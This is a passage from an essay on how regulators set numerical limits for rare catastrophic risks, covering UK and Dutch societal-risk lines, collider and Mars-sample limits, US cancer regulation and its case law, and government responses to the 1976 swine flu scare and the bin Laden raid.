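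The higher figure and the individual limit for new stations both go back to the Barnes inquiry. Most of the deaths the higher figure covers would be from cancers caused by very low doses of radiation spread over a very large population. ONR expects analysts to count deaths for 100 years after the accident, but only within the United Kingdom. It also uses the number of deaths as a stand-in for other effects on society, such as contaminated land and cleanup costs.

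ONR's societal target has no legal force either. The only legal limits among its numerical targets are for radiation doses in normal operation. But if an existing plant misses the target, its operator must show that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term, and inspectors must consider shutting the plant down. ONR also warns inspectors not to get drawn into arguing over small changes to a calculation, because getting an estimate below a target doesn't make an unsafe plant safe.

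### The Dutch guideline and its replacement

For a site that handles dangerous substances, the Dutch guideline was:

F ≤ 0.001 / N²

This limit allows an accident that kills ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years, 100 or more at most once in 10 million years, and 1,000 or more at most once in a billion years. At 100 deaths, it is a thousand times stricter than HSE's line and matches the level at which ONR's inspectors stop asking for further risk reduction. The consultancy Risktec's guide *Societal risk criteria* notes that regulators' criteria vary especially widely for the risk of many deaths in one event.

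The stricter Dutch limit on group risk, the Dutch term for societal risk, was not fully binding. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), by Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a network of Dutch safety specialists, explains that it was only an "orienting value" and that municipalities had some freedom in how they treated it. The limit on individual risk was law. A developer could not build a house where a person standing outdoors all year would have more than a 1 in a million chance of being killed by an accident at the hazardous site.

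A new Environment Act replaced this method in January 2024, after an evaluation concluded that F-N curves didn't fit the way administrators and citizens thought about danger. Officials now map "attention areas" around each hazard, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Within parts of the fire and explosion areas, a municipality can require new buildings to resist heat or blast. Officials use probability mostly to decide which accidents to map. The 2020 plan included any accident more likely than once in a billion years, but officials were still discussing a cut-off of once in 100 million years, the same as in the US rules for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain.

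In *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes* (2025), the consultant Elias den Breejen says that authorities often still use the old calculation of group risk when they decide on extra protection for buildings, and asks whether this makes sense.

### Should large disasters count for more?

The usual argument for a steep line is the public's aversion to deaths that happen all at once, and British safety officials have given it some weight. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on major accident hazards, quotes legal advice that inspectors should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they decide whether a precaution costs too much. Another argument, which doesn't depend on public feeling, is that losing many people at once can also harm the survivors. A town that loses a third of its population in a day may lose its hospital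 staff, its main employer and its council.

But giving disasters extra weight can lead to more deaths overall, for example if a regulator makes companies spend £50 million to prevent one expected death in an explosion when the same money would have prevented 25 deaths on the roads. HSE itself became less sure about the extra weight. In its guidance, it told inspectors that recent research had questioned building the weight into the calculation, and that they should rely on the expected number of deaths a year.

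Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that these lines, whatever their slope, are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Both problems can arise because a site passes or fails on the worst point of its curve. Some invented plants, all judged against the slope −1 line in the table, illustrate this.

Plant A has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and is expected once in 9,000 years. The line allows it only once in 10,000 years, so A fails. Plant B has four possible accidents, which would kill 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people. Their yearly chances are 9 in 1,000, 9 in 10,000, 9 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000. B's curve touches the line at four points but never crosses it, so B passes. Yet on average B would kill more than three times as many people as A, and it could kill 1,000 at once.

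The inconsistency appears when the outcome of a decision is uncertain. Suppose a company can build either plant C, which would kill 10 people once in 600 years, or plant D, which would kill 1,000 people once in 60,000 years. The line rules out both. Now suppose the company offers to toss a coin to choose between them. Before the toss, the yearly chance of at least 10 deaths is about 1 in 1,200 and the chance of 1,000 deaths is 1 in 120,000, both of which the line allows. A regulator who followed the line would have to reject each plant but approve the coin toss.

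Evans and Verlander would instead have officials add up the harm from every possible accident, weighted by its probability, and choose the option with the lowest total. Officials could still treat deaths in a single disaster as worse than the same number of scattered deaths by giving the disaster a higher score for harm. This avoids both problems but removes the ceiling on risk, since a large enough benefit could justify any risk. HSE wanted to keep a ceiling, believing that society finds some risks unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood".

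### Compton and the atmosphere

Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction that burned up the atmosphere or the oceans. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the scientific leaders of the bomb project. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the test if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

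The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), doubts that anybody calculated such a figure. The Los Alamos analysis gave convincing physical reasons why the reaction would not spread, but no probability and no basis for calculating one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the work, about the number. Bethe thought it was far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

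Kent still thinks Compton probably gave the three-in-a-million figure, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account. If so, the figure was one scientist's private limit, adopted secretly in wartime, and it bound nobody else. According to Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Chauncey Starr held that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave the decision to others. In Buck's account, Compton both assessed the risk and decided whether to accept it.

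### Kent's limits for particle colliders

Kent's main subject was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Shortly before it started in 2000, some people worried it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched and eventually consume the Earth.

Two groups of physicists argued on theoretical grounds that the collider would not cause a catastrophe, and most experts found their arguments convincing. Both groups also used evidence from nature to put upper limits on the risk. One relied on the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. Its limits on the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on the assumptions. The other group used the observed rate of exploding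 stars, and its main limit was 1 in 50 million. The true risk could well have been zero.

The first group originally said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. Kent argued that anyone who relies on an upper bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million risk of killing everybody amounts to 120 expected deaths, and no government would authorise an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd".

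Kent then worked out a limit of his own from British policy on nuclear waste. The radiation safety authority there wanted operators to keep reducing a yearly risk until it was below 1 in a million, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. Kent reduced the permitted risk in proportion to the number of deaths:

1 in 1,000,000 × 5 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 10¹⁵ a year

This is the same as extending an F-N line with a slope of −1 from five deaths to six billion. Kent considered the limit lenient because it includes no extra aversion to disasters and leaves out future generations. If the population stayed at ten billion for the next billion years and each person lived for a century, extinction now would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. Counting those lives lowers the limit to about 1 in 10²² a year.

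Kent acknowledged that the calculation leaves out the benefits of the research, and that applying such limits everywhere might stop much ordinary human activity. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that the existence of one risk doesn't justify imposing another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year, for example, could not defend itself by pointing out that nearly everyone alive today will die of natural causes within 120 years.

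It would also be very hard to prove that any activity met Kent's limits. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments contains a serious mistake, and that the yearly chance of catastrophe in those cases is 1 in a million. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of 1 in 10 billion a year, 100,000 times Kent's more lenient limit. HSE also doubted whether its line for chemical plants could be applied to burst dams, so applying such a line to human extinction, from a collider or from AI, takes it much further than its designers intended.

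Kent's limits were not binding. He understood that the US government had approved the collider partly because of the original reassurances, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the physicists revised them. He wanted governments to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in the result.

### The target for Mars samples

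In 2012 a study group convened by the European Science Foundation advised the European Space Agency on a planned mission to bring rocks back from Mars. It recommended a limit of 1 in a million on the chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle above a minuscule size. Engineers working on the joint European and American mission used the figure as a design goal, though it was not legally binding.

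One in a million is far looser than Kent's limits, but it applies to the release of a particle, a much less serious event. The particle could do harm only if it contained something alive that then survived and spread on Earth. Nobody can put a reliable probability on those later steps, so the group set its limit on the release, the only step that engineers can control and test. No spacecraft has yet returned a sample from Mars, so the target has never been used to decide whether to allow a landing.

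## At what level of risk have agencies regulated, and what must they prove?

In the early 1980s, US agencies always regulated a cancer-causing chemical if the most exposed person had more than about a 4 in 1,000 chance of getting cancer from it over a lifetime. If that risk was below 1 in 10,000, they generally left the chemical alone unless it was likely to cause many cancers nationally. Cost decided most of the cases in between. A high risk estimate doesn't by itself allow an agency to act, because the agency usually has to prove that the danger is significant before it can write a rule. When a company needs a licence, the company has to prove that its product is safe.

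### 132 decisions on carcinogens

In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) reviewed 132 federal decisions for which officials had estimated the cancer risk beforehand. They recorded the lifetime risk to the most exposed person and, where they could, the extra cancer deaths a year among everyone exposed. Both figures were upper limits, and some were very loose. For saccharin, the Food and Drug Administration estimated 1,200 deaths a year but said the true number could be as low as zero. Travis and colleagues took the estimates at face value because they were studying how officials had responded to them.

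Agencies always acted on a chemical that threatened few deaths in total if the individual lifetime risk was above about 4 in 1,000. This threshold fell to about 3 in 10,000 as expected deaths approached 250 a year. The threshold below which agencies never acted also fell, from 1 in 10,000 for chemicals with a small total effect to 1 in a million for those that reached the whole US population.

The number of people exposed made little difference by itself. Agencies seem to have responded to the expected number of deaths, which depends on both the population and the risk to each person. If 10,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of cancer from a chemical, one case would be expected in about 70 years. The same risk to each of 230 million people, the US population at the time, would cause about 330 cancers a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reasoned this way when it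 declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. It said the risk to the most exposed neighbours might well have justified a rule, but the total number of cancers was very low.

Between the two levels, agencies regulated only when saving a life cost less than $2 million, or roughly $6 million in 2026 prices. Above the upper level, they acted regardless of cost. The finding about cost is based on only 23 chemicals.

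A lifetime risk of 4 in 1,000 is about 1 in 17,500 a year over 70 years, a little below the 1 in 10,000 that Britain's HSE sets as its limit for the public. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 700,000 a year, close to HSE's broadly acceptable level. The two countries arrived at similar numbers in very different ways, though the comparison is rough because the US figures are upper limits and count cancers, while HSE counts deaths.

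But the US levels changed over time. Travis and colleagues report that before 1980, agencies generally agreed that only a lifetime risk below 1 in a million was too small to regulate, regardless of population size. All the decisions not to regulate larger risks came after 1983, under President Reagan. The sample also excludes hazards that no agency had assessed.

Travis and colleagues were surprised at how consistent the agencies were. In 1987 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, looked more closely at three cases and found that the basis for the decisions was unclear and poorly documented. Both findings can be true, because officials can decide consistently without following a written rule.

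Regulation also left some substantial risks in place. *Determining an acceptable level of risk* (Travis and Hattemer-Frey, 1988) examined 36 carcinogens that agencies had already regulated. For about 30 percent of them, a person exposed to the legal maximum for life would still have had a cancer risk above 1 in 10,000.

### Superfund and the influence of politics

Agencies have sometimes spent far more than $2 million to save a life. Hamilton and Viscusi (1999), in *How costly is “clean”?*, studied 150 sites in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. At most of them, the clean-up would prevent less than a tenth of one expected cancer case and would cost more than $100 million per case. In 1986 Congress told EPA to prefer permanent remedies and meet strict standards, and EPA added cautious assumptions of its own.

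EPA also chose sites by the risk to an individual, with little regard for how many people were exposed. An Independent Institute review of Hamilton and Viscusi's book gives the example of two sites that would each cost $200 million to clean up. At one, 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer. At the other, 40,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. EPA's approach gives the first site priority, although cleaning it up would prevent one cancer and cleaning up the second would prevent four.

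*Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1999), a companion study of 130 sites, found that political variables and biased perceptions of risk largely explained how clean EPA decided to make a site. Officials stayed close to the numbers they had started from and gave too much weight to dangers that came easily to mind. They also treated risks to people who might one day live on a site much like risks to current residents. Politics had the most influence on the least cost-effective clean-ups.

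Hamilton and Viscusi's cost figures probably overstate the waste. *The Superfund Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that they measured benefits mainly in cancers prevented, while the main danger at many old mines is nerve damage from lead. In a study of more than 100 sites, Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper also found that EPA did weigh cost. At larger sites, it would pay up to $40 million extra to incinerate contaminated soil instead of containing it. They found little evidence that the social and economic make-up of the surrounding community affected this choice. That doesn't rule out political influence, because a district's wealth may not reflect how politically active it is.

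### The Benzene case

Benzene, a component of petrol, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had no direct evidence that anyone had died from exposure at 10 parts per million. Instead, under its general policy on carcinogens, it presumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit that employers could feasibly meet.

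The US Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980. The requirement that OSHA first show a "significant" risk comes from this case, in which four of the nine justices read it into the law. A fifth, William Rehnquist, voted against the rule because he thought Congress had given OSHA too much power without guidance. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, was concerned that OSHA's policy could impose enormous costs with little benefit, since a federal research agency had listed 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens that it might cover.

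Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" meant. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that was 2 percent benzene carried a one in a thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The two figures differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to set the threshold between them, which he accepted was largely a question of policy.

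The existence of the risk, however, was a matter of evidence. In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "more likely than not" that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. The harm itself can be much less likely. If OSHA counts a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm as significant, it must show that the risk is probably at least that high.

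Stevens didn't require scientific certainty or an exact probability. OSHA could make cautious assumptions, even if they might overprotect workers, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported those assumptions. Anyone who offered a p(doom) figure as evidence under a similar law would probably need to rely on this allowance.

OSHA lost because it had never made the required finding, and the opinion left open whether the evidence would have supported one. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is a yearly risk of 1 in 90,000, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year working life. OSHA could have argued that this risk was significant, since it was half of Stevens's one in a thousand. Instead it rejected the estimate and said only that the benefits of the new limit were "likely" to be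 "appreciable".

In later rules, OSHA has treated a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as clearly significant. It issued a new benzene rule in 1987, nine years after the first, with the same limit of 1 part per million but this time with a quantitative risk assessment.

OSHA needs stronger grounds to act quickly. It can issue an emergency standard without a hearing, but courts have required it to show a "grave danger" first. OSHA tried to impose an emergency limit on benzene in 1977, but an appeals court blocked it before it took effect.

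### The vinyl chloride ruling and EPA's range

The Clean Air Act required EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants to a level that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". For vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make plastic, EPA had required only that factories cut emissions as far as the best available technology allowed. An environmental group sued, and in 1987 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against EPA in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*.

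The court objected that EPA had never decided whether the remaining emissions were safe. At the hearing, the judges had asked EPA's lawyer about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. The lawyer said EPA could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much for the benefit.

The judges ordered EPA to take two steps instead. First, it had to decide what level of risk was "safe" on health grounds alone. Safe didn't have to mean risk-free, because people accept some danger in ordinary activities such as driving. EPA could then consider cost and technology in setting a stricter limit to provide the ample margin. The margin was also meant to cover scientific uncertainty. Scientists often estimated the risk from low doses by drawing a straight line down from the effects of high ones. The court noted that this method gives an estimate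 of some risk at every dose, whether or not the risk is real.

EPA applied the two steps to benzene in its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989). In the first step, it would normally accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for a person who breathed the highest estimated concentration near a plant all day for 70 years. In the second, it would try to bring the risk below 1 in a million for as many people as possible.

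EPA had considered using a single number, such as one cancer case a year or a maximum individual risk of 1 in a million, but decided that any single measure left out too much. It therefore treats 1 in 10,000 as a presumption, which the number of people affected or the quality of the evidence can override. EPA said it would give less weight to a risk estimate for a possible carcinogen, based on limited animal tests, than to the same estimate for a known human carcinogen.

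The benzene decisions show how EPA applied the range. It required better controls on storage tanks, where the highest individual risk was between 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000. It did not require tighter controls on plants that made ethylbenzene and styrene, where the highest individual risk was 2 in 100,000 and all the plants together were likely to cause one cancer every 300 years. Those controls would have cost about $200,000 a year. Even if they had prevented every case, which they couldn't have, that would have been about $60 million per cancer prevented.

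The table converts these lifetime levels to yearly ones, using 70 years for the public and 45 for workers.

| Level | Lifetime risk | Approximate yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted, few expected deaths (Travis and colleagues) | 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 17,500 |
| Agencies always acted, about 250 expected deaths a year (Travis and colleagues) | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 230,000 |
| Agencies never acted below this, few expected deaths (Travis and colleagues) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
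| Agencies never acted below this, whole US population exposed (Travis and colleagues) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 70 million |
| OSHA treats as clearly significant | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| EPA normally accepts for the most exposed person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
| EPA's aim for as many people as possible | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 70 million |

EPA said in its 1988 proposal that the framework would not apply to its other programmes. Travis and Hattemer-Frey thought regulators could use one set of levels, based on agencies' past practice, more widely. Congress rewrote this part of the Clean Air Act in 1990 so that EPA begins with technology standards, but kept the 1989 approach for judging the risk that remains.

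### Who has to prove what

In US administrative law, whoever proposes a rule normally has to prove the need for it. Congress can change this, and Stevens noted that it had for pesticides. A manufacturer must show that its pesticide remains safe, so EPA can suspend the product without first proving it dangerous. Aircraft makers and reactor applicants also have to demonstrate safety before they can operate.

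Suppose a company sells a new solvent. Some toxicologists think it gives 1 in 100 workers cancer, others think 1 in a million, and nobody has good data. If OSHA can't show that reputable science supports the higher figure, it can't write a rule, and workers go on using the solvent. If the law instead required a licence, the company would have to show that the solvent was safe. Without good data it couldn't, so the solvent would stay off the market.

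Poor evidence favours the company when a regulator must prove harm, and counts against it when the company must prove safety. A company that needs a licence therefore has a strong reason to pay for better studies, while one that faces only a possible rule may prefer not to know. The drawback of licensing is that it also keeps out harmless products whose makers can't yet prove they are harmless. Proposals to license advanced AI would likewise shift the burden of proof to the developer.

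The threshold for a licence can also be much lower. Travis and Hattemer-Frey describe a southern California rule under which the air pollution authority refused a permit to any new project with an estimated risk above 1 in a million. A new plant as risky as the ethylbenzene plants that EPA did not regulate would have had twenty times the permitted risk.

Some laws divide the burden of proof. Under the version of the Clean Air Act at issue in the vinyl chloride case, EPA first had to judge that a pollutant was hazardous and put it on a list. It then had to set a limit, even if the danger was still in doubt, unless public hearings showed that the pollutant was not hazardous.

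### Cost-benefit review

Most major US rules must also go through an economic review. In 1993, President Clinton ordered agencies to assess the costs and benefits of such rules (Robinson 2025, *Guidance Is Not Enough*), and a White House office checks the results. The requirement was still in force in November 2026, when *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) reported a proposal to exempt tax rules from it.

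A presidential order can't override a statute, so EPA still couldn't consider cost when deciding what was "safe" in the first step of the vinyl chloride test. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that OSHA didn't have to weigh costs against benefits when it set limits for toxic substances, because Congress had told it to do what was feasible.

EPA's value of a statistical life was recently about $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast. Economists derive such figures mainly from wages. If workers demand an extra $1,170 a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, 10,000 of them together receive $11.7 million for one expected death. The method is open to the objection Fischhoff and colleagues made to Starr's work, that people may accept a risk without finding it acceptable.

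The result also depends on how officials value preventing harm far in the future. The 2003 White House guidance on these calculations, Circular A-4, tells agencies to discount future costs and benefits by 3 and 7 percent a year. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023 with a version that used 2 percent, but President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 text in January 2025. At a 2 percent rate, preventing a death fifty years from now is worth 37 percent as much as preventing one today, compared with about 3 percent at a 7 percent rate.

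In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two widespread air pollutants. According to ABC News (2026), EPA considered the estimates too uncertain, but its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the agency would still consider lives saved. Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told Newsday that giving no value to expected lives saved was "unprecedented". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out that regulatory analyses have always involved uncertainty.

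EPA's decision matters for any danger that is hard to measure. When officials count the costs of a rule but leave out an uncertain benefit, they in effect value that benefit at zero. Officials who include uncertain benefits have a lot of freedom in choosing their assumptions. EPA projected a net benefit when it scrapped vehicle emissions standards, but an analysis described in Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) corrected EPA's assumptions and accounting errors and found a net loss of $670 billion.

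The value an agency assigns to a life can also change with the government. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value children's lives at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million each. It withdrew the policy in February 2026, partly for fear that courts would strike down rules based on it, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

### Using an old law for a new danger

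An agency also needs a law that covers the hazard. For forty years, if a statute was ambiguous, US courts accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge of it. This was called *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 Supreme Court case. In the vinyl chloride case, the court found that Congress had neither allowed nor forbidden EPA to consider cost, so it applied *Chevron* and let EPA do so as long as its interpretation was reasonable.

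The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can consider the agency's view. Other courts cited the decision more than 400 times in its first six months, according to *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025).

Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024), in *After Chevron*, warn against overstating the change. *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of laws, and courts still give agencies considerable leeway on questions of fact, such as the size of a risk. Congress can also expressly hand a decision to an agency. Barczewski (2024), in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, expects that Congress may do this more often, and that agencies may avoid reading existing laws broadly.

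Overruling Chevron matters most for new technologies, which older statutes don't mention. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* gives the example of the Department of Transportation, which had relied on deference to regulate self-driving vehicles. The 1970 law in the Benzene case covers "toxic materials or harmful physical agents". If OSHA applied that phrase to an AI system, it could no longer win in court by showing that the phrase was ambiguous and its interpretation reasonable. However high its estimate of the risk, it would have to convince a judge that its interpretation was the best reading of the law.

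## How have governments responded to one-off threats with a stated probability?

In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a flu pandemic, although most of its expert advisers privately put the chance of one at between 2 and 20 percent. In 2025 the estimated chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth reached 3.1 percent, and space agencies responded with formal notices and more observations. The probabilities alone don't explain why the first response was so much larger. In these and three other well-known cases, a deadline, a workable plan or a rule agreed beforehand seems to have mattered at least as much as the probability.

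### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, began falling ill with flu, and one died. The government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that four of them, including the dead man, had a swine virus related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, commissioned by a later health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) used files and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, but investigators found no human spread outside the base.

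A panel of outside experts met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, while Edwin Kilbourne, an eminent flu researcher, thought one very likely. The members didn't tell each other their figures, which they regarded as personal judgement rather than science. They also didn't separate the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. The probability of a pandemic as deadly as 1918's was 1 in 2,500 if both chances were 2 percent, and 1 in 25 if both were 20 percent.

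None of these odds reached the President. David Sencer, the head of the CDC, wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, a senior health official answered "unknown". The same day, Mathews told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

An "unknown" probability was probably more persuasive than a low number would have been. Mathews reasoned that the probability had to be greater than zero, and that this was enough reason to act if the government had time. After a pandemic, he said, no politician could tell voters that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2 or 5 percent.

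Time was short because manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs. They had just finished the next season's supply, and once farmers slaughtered the roosters, production could not restart for months. Sencer gave the government two weeks to decide and asked for $134 million. The deadline applied only to making the vaccine, but he had combined that decision with the decision to inject everybody. Russell Alexander, a member of the panel, had asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead, but got no answer. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to work, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time.

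President Ford met a group of scientists on 24 March and asked for a show of hands, and everyone raised a hand. Alexander wasn't there, and one person at the meeting later regretted not saying that the government should wait for a real threat. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, and Congress approved $135 million in April.

The experts' private odds varied enough to support a decision for or against the programme. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. At a probability of 10 percent, which they used in one calculation, the expected loss is $600 million, more than four times what Congress spent. At 2 percent it is $120 million, slightly less than Congress spent. This comparison is crude and favours the programme, because it assumes that the vaccine would have prevented the whole loss.

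Vaccination began on 1 October, after a long delay over who would pay if the vaccine harmed people. More than 40 million people had the injection, but the pandemic never came. Doctors then reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis, among vaccinated people. The syndrome seemed to be about eleven times as common among them as among others, though the risk of getting it was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it about 1 in 2 million. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December.

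A one-off risk of death of 1 in 2 million from the vaccine was enough to end the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, because by December the vaccine appeared to offer almost no benefit. That risk is half the yearly risk that Britain's HSE considers broadly acceptable. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) argues that if the virus had been spreading, its dangers would have far outweighed those of the vaccine.

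In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg say the government should have made the vaccine but waited for an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, before using it. They also wanted experts to state their odds. Two people who give different numbers have to explain why, which reveals assumptions that a phrase like "strong possibility" hides. But Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the department's top doctor, were proud of refusing to give Mathews and Ford a number.

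Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme, reply that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They also say that CDC played down the comparison with 1918 and that one of Mathews's staff raised it with the White House. Their account is hard to reconcile with Sencer's own memo, which gave the 1918 death toll in its opening list of facts. But they accept that starting mass vaccination on the evidence from Fort Dix is open to serious question.

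### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, a few weeks before the 11 September attacks. Cheney replied that if there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ..." The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in a 2006 book and read Cheney's reply aloud in PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*.

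Cheney used 1 percent to describe how small a chance would be enough to act on, not to estimate the threat's probability. By Suskind's account, nobody in the room had calculated one. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind quotes Cheney as adding that the issue wasn't "finding a preponderance of evidence". This standard is nearly the opposite of the one in the Benzene case, where the main opinion required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

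Nobody could follow the rule literally, because acting can be dangerous too. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the scientists are building a bomb for al-Qaeda, and a 1 percent chance that an attack on their laboratory would start a nuclear war. A government that treated both as certain would have to both attack the laboratory and refrain from attacking it. The rule also ignores the cost of acting, which was the deciding factor in most cases of intermediate risk in the study of carcinogens by Travis and colleagues.

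Suskind says the doctrine guided US policy for years. But Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), a review of his book, points out that the Bush administration had not treated every 1 percent threat as a certainty. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a poor test of the doctrine, because many officials believed that Iraq probably had banned weapons. Officials seem to have used the doctrine mainly as permission to act without proof when they already wanted to act.

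### The raid on bin Laden's compound

In the summer of 2010, US intelligence officers followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and suspected that bin Laden lived there. Officials had to estimate the probability of something that was already either true or false, and that offered an opportunity rather than a threat. In March 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was there. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the reported answers. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95 percent, most people said about 80, the agency's deputy director Michael Morell said 60, and a few said 40 or even 30. Obama complained that the discussion had left him more confused rather than more certain, and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

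Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range like this always implies a single number. Imagine two urns of 100 marbles, one with 40 red marbles and the other with 80. If you pick an urn at random and draw a marble, the chance that it is red is 60 percent, the average of the chances for the two urns. Likewise, if estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent are equally believable, their average of 69 percent is the right figure to act on. Obama settled on 50, which in effect gave extra weight to the lowest estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser think that estimate deserved less weight than the others, because it came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the evidence.

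However, the result depends on whose opinions are counted. Time's *How It Went Down* lists CIA director Leon Panetta at 80 percent, Morell at 60, and Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, at 40. Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Vice President Joe Biden were well below that. If Gates and Biden each thought 25 percent, the average of the five is 46. Obama's 50/50 may therefore have summarized his senior advisers' views fairly, even if it summarized the analysts' views poorly.

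The difference between 50 and 69 percent may not have mattered. If the benefit of killing bin Laden was twice the harm of raiding the wrong house, a raid was worthwhile at any probability above one in three. The choice of method probably mattered more. Obama had put aside a drone strike partly because the United States might never find out whom it had killed. Bombing the compound would have killed about 20 women and children who lived there. A raid put American troops at more risk, but they would find out whether bin Laden was there and could collect his papers.

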